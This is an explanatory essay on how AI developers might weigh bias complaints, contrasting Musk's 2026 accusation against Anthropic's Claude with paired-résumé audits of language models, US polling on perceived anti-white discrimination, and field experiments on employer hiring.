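# Perceived and measured discrimination, and how AI developers should weigh complaints of bias

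## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI language models have to decide what to do when someone tells them that a model is unfair to a group of people. In a prominent case on 12 February 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote to Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, on the social network X: "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men." He called this "misanthropic and evil" and told the company to fix it (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil' Amid Race Posts*, 2026). Musk was replying to Anthropic's announcement that it had raised $30 billion, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* (2026). He gave no example of anything Claude had written.

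Musk had a commercial interest in the matter, and it changed direction within three months. In May SpaceX, his rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, leased Anthropic a data centre that Musk had built to train Grok. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reported an analyst's estimate that the deal would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Musk now wrote that no one at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector" and that Claude would "probably be good", as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. By November Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX computing, a maximum that can still be lowered, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). A rival's motive is some reason to doubt a charge made without evidence, and a supplier's motive is as much a reason to doubt praise.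 Neither motive settles whether Claude treats a white or a Chinese person worse than anyone else, so the developer still has to decide what to do with the claim.

### Four meanings of "discrimination"

In another post that February, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk wrote of "unrelenting hate and poisonous propaganda" in the West against "anyone white, straight or male". This expresses a group-level belief, which is a person's view of how much discrimination a whole group faces, and pollsters often ask about such beliefs. A reported experience is what a person says has happened to them because of their group. A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Differential treatment is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people who are alike except for their group. Musk's charge against Claude is literally about a feeling, and the closest thing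 a developer can check is differential treatment.

The four can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company advertises a job that requires a licence and interviews only people who hold one. The applicants differ only in race and in whether they hold the licence.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Held the licence | 600 | 400 |
| Got an interview | 120 | 100 |
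| Interview rate, all applicants | 12% | 10% |
| Interview rate, licence holders | 20% | 25% |

The disparity is 2 percentage points (pp, the plain difference between two percentages) in favour of white applicants. The differential treatment is 5 pp in favour of Black applicants. Both figures are correct. (Swap the labels and the arithmetic still works; the example has no bearing on which way real employers lean.)

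Suppose a pollster asks the white applicants whether the company discriminates against white people, and 500 say yes. Asked whether it has happened to them, 100 say yes. If white licence holders had been interviewed at the same rate as Black licence holders, 150 white applicants would have had interviews instead of 120. White applicants therefore lost 30 interviews because of the company's treatment, though nobody can tell which applicants lost them. At least 70 of the 100 are wrong about their own case, and some of them may not even have held the licence, but they are right that the company disfavours white applicants. A Black applicant who sees only the overall interview rates, 12% for white applicants and 10% for Black applicants, could reasonably believe the opposite, but would be wrong about differential treatment.

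People can also be right about the direction of discrimination but wrong about its size. A perception gap is the difference between what people believe about discrimination against a group and what measurements show. If the white applicants guess on average that being white puts a licence holder at a 15 pp disadvantage, and the measured disadvantage is 5 pp, the perception gap is 10 pp.

The licence rule may itself be a problem. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a reference work on how social scientists should measure discrimination in the United States, defines discrimination to include both differential treatment and "differential effect". Differential effect occurs when a decision-maker relies on an inadequately justified factor other than race and this disadvantages a racial group. (US law has narrower counterparts, disparate treatment and disparate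 impact.) If people without the licence could do the job just as well, a rule that shuts out 600 Black applicants and 400 white ones might be discriminatory in this second sense, but the disparity alone isn't enough to establish that. The same book lists large disparities, such as 2002 unemployment rates of 10.3% among Black workers and 5.1% among white workers, without concluding how much of them discrimination caused.

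### What a complaint and an audit can each see

A complaint is a claim by a user, affected person, campaigner or official that a system treated someone unfairly. An audit is a test designed to find differences in how a system treats groups, whether or not anyone has complained. In a paired test, a common audit design, the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job candidates matched on schooling, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, and the model had to answer yes or no for each candidate. Any gap between the groups can come only from pairs in which the two answers differ.

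The rejected applicant sees only her own outcome and doesn't know how the company would have treated the same application under another name. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling reports, because a person who suffers harm can't tell an isolated incident from a pattern without comparing her case with others. Two of the paper's quantities are useful here. The report-to-incidence ratio is the number of complaints a group files divided by the number of harmful events it suffered. If 15 white applicants complain about the invented company, the ratio is 15/30, or 0.5. In practice the developer sees the 15 complaints and has to work out the number of harmful events. Relative risk is one group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the comparison population. White applicants lost 30 interviews per 1,000 people (3%) and all applicants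 together lost 30 per 2,000 (1.5%), so the relative risk for white applicants is 2.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling reports but grants that some problems show up in a single case. In March 2026 a user posted a screenshot in which Claude, told to describe "white pride" in one word, answered "Racism", and for "black pride" answered "Empowerment". Garcia (2026), in *Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, slammed by Elon Musk for anti-white responses*, reported that Blaze News, a conservative outlet, had reproduced both answers. This complaint is much more useful than Musk's of the month before, because anyone can rerun the prompts. But it establishes something fairly narrow, because white supremacists have long used "white pride" as a slogan, so the two phrases differ in more than the group they name, and describing a phrase in one word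 is different from making a decision about a person.

Detecting a gap of 1 or 2 percentage points requires thousands of outcomes. An auditor has them, but compares them only along dimensions chosen in advance. Gao and colleagues compared Black names with white names, and men with women. Their design could not have detected hostility to Chinese people or to heterosexuals, so it can address only part of what Musk alleged. The National Research Council acknowledged in its volume that white people may face discrimination but explicitly left the subject out, partly because disadvantaged groups have suffered discrimination more often.

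The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of groups. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which 19 models rated short, bland self-introductions under different names. Hireability was the only dimension on which minority names were consistently rated more favorably. An auditor who measured only hireability would have been misled about those models.

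### How a model comes to treat groups differently

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text (pre-training), and it picks up whatever associations between groups and traits the text contains. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better (post-training, or alignment). Often a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate the human judgements and scores the first model's answers in their place. Finally, a business deploys the result with its own instructions. A difference between groups can enter at any of these stages.

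The most direct evidence on post-training comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). The study compared ten matched pairs of models, before and after post-training, on choices between two résumés that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Its figures imply that the advantage grew from about 2% to about 10% for Black candidates and from about 3% to about 13% for women, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to about 8%. Some of this growth reflects a general increase in how strongly the models responded to differences between résumés. They also barely responded to qualifications before post-training, and the weight they gave to qualifications rose by 235% to 352%, compared with 413% for race and 396% for gender. A correlation in the training data suggests a possible reason why disabled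 candidates were penalized while Black candidates and women were favored. In the one model family with fully open data, safety examples that advocate a group's equality covered disability 40% less often than race.

Post-training doesn't erase everything a model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models kept a relative preference for words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models for words about love and friendship. The study concerned values, but associations about demographic groups could persist in the same way. The human judgements used to train reward models aren't neutral either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions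 of several demographic groups poorly and can reward stereotypes.

The deploying business's instructions can then bring out a difference that the developer never saw. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that showed almost no gap on simple hiring prompts. (Marks works at Anthropic, and one of the models was Claude 4 Sonnet.) When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, text from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer's wording can also work against Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers, and the Black personas received the lowest scores when job adverts used coded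 exclusionary language. So a developer who tries to reproduce a complaint without the business's instructions may fail even when the complaint is accurate.

None of these stages copies how employers behave, so a model's bias can differ from that of the society around it in size or even in direction. Wang and colleagues compared their results with a review of field experiments in which employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses; the models chose Black candidates 9% more often. Employers gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses, while the models chose them 6% less often. The human and machine tests differed in design, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but the design differences are unlikely to explain a reversal in direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result from Japan, where models scored women higher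 in a setting modelled on a historically male-dominated corporate culture. Gao and colleagues also found that the direction differed between older and newer language models. A developer therefore can't tell which group a given model disfavours from knowing which group employers disfavour.

### Two answers

Surveys find that many white Americans believe white people face discrimination, while far fewer report experiencing it, and most field experiments on hiring find that Black applicants face the larger disadvantage. Based on that gap, one answer to the developer's question is to discount complaints from people who overestimate the discrimination against their group. The reasoning is that they will probably also complain more often when nothing is wrong, so their complaints are weaker evidence. This rule doesn't fit Musk's post well, because he also named Asians, Chinese people in particular,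 heterosexuals and men, and a discount based on what white Americans believe about white people would cover only one item on his list.

The rival answer is that the developer should judge each complaint only by testing the model. Beliefs about discrimination mostly concern employers, schools and the country as a whole, whereas the complaint concerns a system that the developer can test as often as it likes. Anthropic has taken roughly this approach to political bias. When critics called its models uniquely biased, it cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most competitors' models. But the company chose which tests to cite, and a test of political leaning doesn't show whether a model is biased by race or sex.

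Testing also takes money and staff time. A developer with more complaints than it can test has to choose which to test first, and its view of who is credible can again affect that choice. Whether the perception gap should count in judging credibility depends on whether people who are wrong about discrimination in society are also more likely to be wrong about a particular model, which neither answer can assume.

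## What Americans believe about discrimination against white people

The case for discounting some complaints starts from surveys of beliefs about discrimination against whole groups. In a well-known one, *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing* (2011), Norton and Sommers asked 208 Black and 209 white Americans to rate how much discrimination Black people and white people each faced in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much").

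Black and white respondents both thought that Black people faced heavy discrimination in the 1950s, that white people faced little, and that anti-Black bias had declined since. White respondents also thought that anti-white bias had grown as anti-Black bias shrank, while Black respondents saw only a modest rise in anti-white bias. On average, white respondents rated anti-white bias in the 2000s more than a point higher than anti-Black bias, according to Tufts Now's *Whites Believe They Are Victims of Racism More Often Than Blacks*, a summary from Sommers' university. About 11% of them gave anti-white bias the maximum score of 10, and 2% gave anti-Black bias a 10. Norton and Sommers called the white respondents' view "zero-sum" thinking, meaning that people treat one group's gain as the other group's loss.

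The sample is small for a claim about a whole country, since 11% of 209 is about 23 people and 2% is about 4. All the ratings also come from one survey, so the rising line for anti-white bias shows what people believed about the past shortly before 2011, not how opinion changed over time. Anyone who had been an adult in the 1950s was by then close to 70 or older.

In larger surveys since then, more white adults have reported discrimination against minorities than against white people. In *Discrimination in America* (2017), by NPR, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 84% of white adults said there was discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities, and 55% said there was discrimination against white people. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *The public is skeptical about the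 effectiveness of DEI initiatives* (2025) that 39% of white adults saw a great deal or quite a bit of discrimination against Black people, and 18% saw as much against white people. These surveys measure shares of people rather than average ratings, so they don't strictly contradict the 2011 result, but they suggest it poorly describes white Americans as a whole.

In *White (but Not Black) Americans Continue to See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game*, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022) collected new data nearly a decade after the original study. White liberals, moderates and conservatives all still saw racism as zero-sum, and Black respondents still did not. White liberals thought white people were winning by a lot, and white moderates thought they were winning by a little. Only white conservatives thought white people were losing.

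### The 2017 survey of beliefs and experiences

The NPR survey is unusually useful because the pollsters asked the same people whether a group faces discrimination and whether they had experienced it themselves. They interviewed 3,453 adults by telephone, 902 of them white, between 26 January and 9 April 2017. When asked whether there "is or is not discrimination against white people in America today", 55% of white respondents said there is and 43% said there is not.

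The interviewers then asked about specific situations, such as whether a person had "ever personally experienced discrimination when applying for jobs because you are white". Nineteen percent said yes about job applications, 13% about pay or promotion, and 11% about applying to or attending college. Ten percent reported discrimination by police, and 5% or fewer reported it in housing, in medical care, or in voting and politics. Slightly more people reported slurs (23%) than any of these. The pollsters asked half the sample each question about institutions, and only if they had been in that situation, so each of those figures comes from about 450 people or fewer.

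Some news coverage confused the belief that white people face discrimination with personal experience of it. MPR News' *Majority of white Americans say they face discrimination* (2017) reported that 55% of white people say "they face discrimination on the job, in education" and in other ways, but the 55% had answered a question about white people in general. A reader could easily conclude that more than half of white Americans say they have been discriminated against at work, when 19% said this had happened to them in job applications and 13% in pay and promotion.

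The gap between 55% and 19% can't measure exaggeration, because the "is or is not" question asked only whether any discrimination against white people exists. If 19% of white job-seekers really had suffered discrimination, and some of it was recent, the correct answer to that question would be yes for everybody, and the 43% who said no would be wrong. The 55% also covers discrimination of every kind, while the 19% covers only one. At least 23% of white people must have had some experience to report, because that many reported slurs. *Race and other sociodemographic categories are differentially linked to multiple dimensions of interpersonal-level discrimination* cites a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which 30% of white respondents said they had encountered racial discrimination at some time, but only 2% said it happened to them regularly.

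White people who believed in anti-white discrimination were more likely to report experiencing it. Among believers, 31% reported it in job applications, 19% in pay or promotion and 18% in college, compared with 1%, 5% and 4% of those who did not believe in it. Much of this gap is to be expected, since a person who says it happened to her can hardly deny that it happens. The few who did both may have been thinking of something long ago, because the belief question was about "today" and the experience questions covered a lifetime. But about seven in ten believers reported no discrimination against themselves in applying for jobs, so their belief must have come from another part of their lives or from something other than their own experience. The pollsters said their data can't show whether experiences lead to the belief or the belief leads people to interpret experiences as discrimination.

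### Why people report less for themselves than for their group

Members of many groups report less discrimination against themselves than against their group, a pattern called the personal-group discrepancy. Psychologists first described it in non-dominant groups. Faye Crosby found it in the early 1980s among employed women in Massachusetts, and Donald Taylor and colleagues (1990) found it among Haitian and Indian immigrant women in Montreal. So the discrepancy among white Americans is not evidence that their beliefs are less reliable than those of other groups.

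Crosby's explanation was that people play down what happens to them, because admitting to being a victim is unpleasant and usually means accusing a particular boss or colleague. If that is the main reason, the personal reports are too low and the group-level beliefs may be about right. Another explanation is that people overestimate how common discrimination is because they hear a great deal about it from the news and from politicians. A court case with only a few plaintiffs can persuade millions of people that such discrimination happens. *Information about the US racial demographic shift triggers concerns about anti-White discrimination* lists several cases that reached the Supreme Court, including one that a mostly white group of firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, won in 2009.

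Two other explanations don't require anyone to be wrong. First, a person who doesn't get a job rarely learns why, whereas a belief about the group can draw on many people's stories and on statistics. Tang and Thomson-Deveaux (2025), in *Americans' views on racial discrimination have shifted substantially in 4 years*, quoted Pete Parra, an Arizona man worried about his two adult Hispanic sons' job applications. If employers pass them over, he said, "they're not going to know (why)." Second, a woman may compare her pay with that of other women she knows when asked about herself, but compare women with men when asked about women in general. Both answers can be accurate. At the invented company with the licence rule, for example, far more white applicants believed in discrimination than reported it, and those who believed in it were right about the company.

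The NPR pollsters also asked about the places where people live, which allows a partial test. Between 83% and 90% of white respondents rejected statements that white people in their own area have fewer opportunities, for instance in employment, because of their race. Since 55% believed that white people face discrimination in the country, at least 38% must have believed this while rejecting a statement of that kind about their own area (55 + 83 − 100 = 38). A tendency to play down one's own misfortune doesn't explain this well, because it isn't embarrassing to admit that one's neighbours are treated unfairly. A better explanation is that people know their own area from experience and most of the country from reports, which may or may not be accurate. The local question is more demanding, though, because someone can believe that a few local employers discriminate without thinking that white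 people there have fewer opportunities overall.

### Party and race in the recent polls

The fullest recent figures are in Pew Research Center's *How Much Discrimination Do Americans Say Groups Face in the U.S.?* (2025). Pew surveyed 3,589 adults from 7 to 13 April 2025 and asked "how much discrimination there is against each of these groups in our society today". Half the sample (1,797 people) answered about white people: 12% said "a lot", 26% "some", 31% "only a little" and 30% "none at all".

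Forty-five per cent of white adults said that white people face at least some discrimination, compared with 27% of Hispanic, 24% of Black and 20% of Asian adults. People in other groups also tended to see more discrimination against their own group than outsiders did. Eighty-two per cent of Asian adults saw discrimination against Asian people, compared with 64% to 69% of the other groups, and 72% of women saw at least some against women, compared with 54% of men. Seventy per cent of Black adults said Black people face a lot of discrimination, and no more than 40% of any other group agreed.

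Americans' views differ more by party than by race. The table gives the share who said each group faces some or a lot of discrimination, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Discrimination against | All adults, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 74% | 94% | 54% | 66% |
| Hispanic people | 72% | 90% | 54% | 66% |
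| Asian people | 66% | 83% | 51% | 66% |
| White people | 38% | 21% | 55% | 66% |

The Democratic figures range from 21% to 94%. The Republican figures were within four points of one another in 2025 and identical in 2024. Republicans as a whole, then, are about equally likely to see at least some discrimination against white people and against Black people, rather than mostly saying that white people have it worse.

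Among Republicans, 62% of white respondents saw at least some discrimination against white people, compared with 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian respondents, though the Hispanic and Asian samples each had fewer than 100 people. In a 2017 NPR survey, 74% of white Republicans and 28% of white Democrats said discrimination against white people exists. An AI developer who knows only that someone is white can therefore infer rather little about what that person believes on this question.

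The party gap has grown partly because fewer Democrats see discrimination against white people. The share who see at least "some" has fallen steadily since about 2000 in two separate collections of polls, according to FiveThirtyEight's *How White Victimhood Fuels Republican Politics*. Among all adults, six Pew surveys from 2017 to 2025 show no clear trend. The share answering "a lot" stayed between 10% and 14%, and the share answering "some" or "a lot" stayed between 37% and 44%.

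Musk's complaint about Claude also named men and Asians. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that men face at least some discrimination (42% against 27%), and Republican men are especially likely to say so (51%). Democrats, however, are far more likely than Republicans to see discrimination against Asian people. Pew's list of 20 groups did not include heterosexuals, and it did not list Chinese people separately.

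In an AP-NORC poll of 1,437 adults from 10 to 14 July 2025, 15% said white people face "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of discrimination, about the same as in April 2021, Tang and Thomson-Deveaux reported. (The polling centre's own summary gives this loosely as 1 in 10.) The figure was 18% among white adults and 6% among Black adults. In the same poll, 39% of white adults, 21% of Hispanic adults and 13% of Black adults said that DEI, the diversity, equity and inclusion programmes that many employers and universities adopted, increases discrimination against white people. The gap between 39% and 18% means that at least a fifth of white adults think DEI increases discrimination against white people but don't think white people face a high level of it. A yes-or-no question about discrimination would not capture this moderate view.

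In February, YouGov (2026), a polling company, found that 41% of Americans considered racism a big problem, up from 32% in January 2025. The share was 69% among Democrats and 16% among Republicans. The question did not specify which race suffers from racism, so Republicans worried about anti-white racism could have called it a big problem, but few did. Together with Pew's 55%, this suggests that many Republicans who see discrimination against white people don't regard it as severe, although the polls were ten months apart and one asked about "racism" while the other asked about "discrimination".

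For *People and Parties* (2026), YouGov asked 2,207 adult citizens from 15 to 20 April how big a problem various things are "among members of the Democratic Party". On anti-white bias, 34% said it was a major problem, 20% a minor one and 46% not a problem. Respondents were judging the attitudes of one party's members, so their answers can't update Pew's figure for discrimination in society, and a headline that a third of Americans see anti-white bias as a major problem would misreport them.

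### How the wording sets the headline

Whether a headline is alarming or dull depends mostly on which answers the pollster counts together. A news story could report any of the percentages below as the share who think white people face discrimination.

| Survey | Answers counted | Among | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | "Only a little", "some" or "a lot" | All adults | 69% |
| Pew, 2025 | "Some" or "a lot" | All adults | 38% |
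| AP-NORC, 2025 | "Quite a bit" or "a great deal" | All adults | 15% |
| Pew, 2025 | "A lot" | All adults | 12% |
| NPR and partners, 2017 | It exists (yes or no) | White adults | 55% |
| Pew, 2025 | "Some" or "a lot" | White adults | 45% |
| AP-NORC, 2025 | "Quite a bit" or "a great deal" | White adults | 18% |

Pew's 69%, 38% and 12% all come from the same people's answers in the same week, so the differences between them don't reflect differences in opinion. The fall from 55% to 18% among white adults spans eight years and three pollsters, so opinion could have changed, but Pew's trend for all adults was nearly flat over the same years, which makes wording the more likely cause.

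Pew ran its survey in February and March 2017, while NPR's was also under way, and 73% of all adults said there was at least "only a little" discrimination against white people. The share among white adults was presumably at least as high, since they see more of it than other adults do. Yet only 55% of white adults told NPR's interviewers that it exists. Some of the difference may come from the method, since Pew surveyed people online and NPR by telephone. But it seems that many people who would choose "only a little" on a form will say "there is not" when they have just two options. If so, a yes in the NPR survey meant more than "above zero" to many respondents, even though they were asked only whether discrimination exists.

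Measuring the gap between perceived and actual discrimination requires putting both in the same units, and survey answers like "some" and "quite a bit" have no units. One person may call a 2 percentage point disadvantage in hiring "some discrimination" and another may call it "only a little", and neither is factually wrong. Comparisons between groups on the same scale avoid this problem. When a respondent says that white people face more discrimination than Black people do, as Norton and Sommers' white respondents did on average, a researcher can check that claim against evidence.

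### What might cause the belief

Some groups of white Americans are more likely than others to believe that white people face discrimination. In the NPR survey, 65% of white people without a college degree held this belief, compared with 38% of those with one. It was also more common in the South (67%) than in the Northeast (43%), and among people with household incomes below $50,000 (a little over 60%) than among those above $75,000 (48%). These traits overlap with one another and with party, so the simple percentages can't show how each relates to the belief on its own. The differences could reflect worse treatment of poorer white people, different sources of news, or both.

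Experiments can do better because the researcher decides who gets which information. *Information about the US racial demographic shift triggers concerns about anti-White discrimination* (2017) reports that white Americans became more concerned about anti-white discrimination after learning that white people are on course to become a minority of the population. This news contains no evidence about how employers or universities treat anyone, so any concern it raises must be a reaction to losing numbers and status, or a forecast of future treatment.

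Wilkins and Kaiser (2014) found that news of progress towards racial equality led white participants to perceive more anti-white bias, but only if they already considered the American social order fair. This fits the zero-sum account, but an effect limited to people with one outlook gives developers little basis for expecting more complaints from white users as a whole whenever another group's position improves. Large national surveys from 2012 and 2016 fit the account badly. If people thought of discrimination as zero-sum, those who saw less of it against Black people should have seen more of it against white people. Among 4,171 white Democrats and Republicans, the two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.02), and among the white Republicans alone they had a weak positive correlation (0.13). The surveys did not test how people react to news of progress, so they are evidence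 about zero-sum beliefs in general, not about the experiment.

Pew's figures for Republicans also fit poorly with the zero-sum account. Between February 2024 and April 2025, the share of Republicans who saw at least some discrimination against Black people fell by 12 points. On a zero-sum view, the share who saw it against white people should have risen, but it fell by 11 points. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and perhaps many Republicans felt better about the country. A change in a group average doesn't rule out zero-sum thinking in individuals, but this one suggests that answers about discrimination against white people vary with how satisfied people generally are with who is in charge.

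Some answers may express loyalty more than belief. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 30% of respondents called white supremacy a major problem among Democrats, and 34% said the same of anti-white bias. Some of the 30% may have meant it, but many were probably people who dislike the Democratic Party and agreed with most of the bad things on the list. To the extent that answers about anti-white discrimination also express loyalty, they are poor evidence of how carefully the same people would judge something that happened to them, such as an answer they got from a chatbot.

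## Whether those beliefs exceed measured discrimination

To find a perception gap, researchers have to compare beliefs about discrimination with a measurement of it. Psychologists have used people's own reports of discrimination, and economists have tested how employers respond to fictitious job applicants. The most direct comparison of beliefs with reports is a 2020 study by Megan Earle and Gordon Hodson, psychologists at Brock University in Canada.

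### Beliefs and reported experience

Earle and Hodson combined four sources and kept only the data on Black and white Americans.

| Source | Years | What it records | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| National election surveys | 2012 and 2016 | How much discrimination respondents think each group faces | Not examined |
| General Social Survey | 2002 to 2018 | Whether workers feel discriminated against on the job because of race | Fell among Black workers, no clear change among white workers |
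| FBI statistics | 1996 to 2017 | Number of victims of anti-Black and anti-white hate crimes | Fell for both, with a rise after 2015 |
| Panel study of midlife | 1995 to 2014 | How often the same people meet with rudeness, insults, poor service and the like | Fell for both, faster among Black participants |

Black people reported more discrimination than white people throughout. In the first wave of the panel, Black participants averaged 2.11 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and white participants averaged 1.38. None of the three series shows a clear rise for white people, which contradicts the zero-sum view. But the data end in 2018, so they can't show whether anything changed when many companies expanded their diversity programmes in 2020.

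Beliefs on a five-point scale are hard to compare with yes-or-no answers and counts of victims, so Earle and Hodson converted everything into standardised scores, which divide a difference by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). They then compared the gap between Black and white people's experiences with the gap each group of respondents perceived.

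| | Standardised gap between Black and white people |
|---|---|
| Reported experience | 0.86 |
| Perceived by white Republicans | 0.61 |
| Perceived by all white respondents | 1.05 |
| Perceived by white Democrats | 1.74 |
| Perceived by Black respondents | 2.06 |

If these numbers are right, white Republicans underestimated how much more discrimination Black people face, and white Democrats overestimated it by a factor of two. White respondents as a whole came closest, though they saw a slightly larger gap than the measured one. The paper's summary lists them among those who saw too small a gap, but its figures don't support this. These results give little support to the usual story that white Americans exaggerate their own group's troubles and everyone else sees the matter clearly.

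More surprisingly, every group of respondents rated discrimination against white people lower than white people's reports of their own experience. Those reports had a standardised score of 2.92, while the ratings ranged from 1.90 among Black respondents to 2.47 among white Republicans. Taken literally, these scores mean that Americans of both races and both parties underestimate anti-white discrimination.

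### Whether the scores share a unit

That second result is probably an artefact. Earle and Hodson compared each average with zero, but the lowest possible score on two of the scales was 1. A respondent who thought white people faced no discrimination scored 1 out of 5, and a panel member who never experienced mistreatment scored 1 out of 4. The standardised score is the average divided by the standard deviation, so it rises when respondents agree with one another, even if they agree that there is no discrimination. Suppose 99% of respondents said white people faced no discrimination and 1% chose the next answer up. The average would be 1.01 and the standard deviation about 0.1, giving a standardised score of about 10. That is about four times the score for white respondents in the study (2.31), even though almost everyone in the example perceived no discrimination against white people.

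The gaps between groups are more reliable, because subtracting one average from another removes the arbitrary starting point. But the gaps in belief and experience still don't share a unit. The spread in beliefs reflects how much respondents disagree about the gap, while the spread in experience reflects how much people's lives differ. White Democrats saw a gap of 1.60 points on the five-point scale and white Republicans saw one of 0.55, so the parties do differ. Which is closer to the truth depends on how many points 0.86 standard deviations of experience should correspond to, and there is no good way to work that out.

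Another difficulty is that Earle and Hodson used the number of hate-crime victims and describe no adjustment for population. Of the 88,738 victims, about 77% were targeted in anti-Black crimes and 23% in anti-white ones, a ratio of a little over three to one. The United States has roughly five white residents for every Black resident, so the ratio per person is closer to 17 to one. Adjusting for population would widen the measured gap and move it towards what Democrats and Black respondents believed, perhaps far enough to remove their apparent overestimate.

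It is also unclear whether reported experience counts as a measurement at all. Workers, like rejected applicants, rarely see how the employer treated anyone else. The workplace question covers only people who have a job, which leaves out anyone an employer turned away. The panel's questions about rudeness and insults don't mention race. By the panel's third wave, only about 90 Black participants remained, and those who dropped out had reported more discrimination at the start than those who stayed.

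Earle and Hodson acknowledge that the personal-group discrepancy may lead Black people to underreport discrimination, in which case the true gap is wider and Republicans are less accurate than the scores indicate. They consider the hate-crime counts more objective because the police help decide whether a crime was racially motivated. That is fair, but hate crimes are rare and mostly unrelated to what a person believes about hiring or college admissions.

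More recent reports show the same pattern as the older ones, though the difference between groups is smaller than many people might expect. Pincus's *Reverse Discrimination?* cites a 2023 survey in which 54% of Black, 50% of Latino, 42% of Asian and 38% of white Americans said they had personally experienced discrimination in the past year. As Pincus describes it, the question wasn't limited to race, so some of the white respondents who said yes may have been thinking of their age, sex or religion.

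### Sending employers matched applications

Experiments on employers avoid most of these problems, because the researcher controls what the employer sees and doesn't rely on anyone's impression of how they were treated. In the best-known early example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé either a distinctively white name, such as Emily or Greg, or a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Random assignment made the two groups of résumés equally good on average, so a difference in replies must come from the names. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names.

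Kline, Rose and Walters reported the largest American experiment of this kind in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Between October 2019 and spring 2021, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level vacancies at 108 very large companies. They planned to send each vacancy eight applications in four pairs, a day or two apart. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Software chose the rest of each application at random, including work history, school and age. They then recorded whether the company tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days.

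Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for small chance differences between résumés, Kline and colleagues put the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. A Black applicant would need to send about 109 applications to get as many replies as a white applicant got from 100. Secondary accounts give slightly different figures. Pincus, for example, reports 97 employers and a 9.5% gap, which probably come from a later analysis in which the same economists left out some companies.

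Kline and colleagues compared the first names within each combination of race and sex and found no detectable differences in contact rates. This is evidence against the common objection that employers respond to the social class suggested by a name like Lakisha, as well as to race. If class mattered much, some Black names should do noticeably worse than others, because the families who choose them differ in income and education. Employers might still have acted on assumptions about the average productivity of Black workers rather than on dislike, but they would have treated applicants differently either way, and American law forbids both.

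Whether a gap of 2.1 percentage points is large depends partly on how it is expressed. Kline and colleagues compare their result with those of two other experiments, by John Nunley and colleagues (2015) and by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018).

| Experiment | Contact rate, Black names | Gap in pp | Gap as a share of the Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004 | 6.5% | 3.2 | 50% |
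| Agan and Starr, 2018 | about 10% | 2.4 | 23% |
| Nunley and colleagues, 2015 | about 15% | 2.6 | 17% |
| Kline and colleagues, 2022 | 23.0% | 2.1 | 9% |

The gap in percentage points is fairly stable across the four experiments, and the proportional gap shrinks mainly because employers in the later ones replied to more applicants. A 2017 meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues found that white applicants in American experiments typically get 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, which means Black applicants get 26% fewer. Wang and colleagues compare their language models with a review of field experiments that found a larger shortfall, 32%. According to Pincus, all 28 such experiments since 1989 found that employers contacted applicants with Black or Latino names less often.

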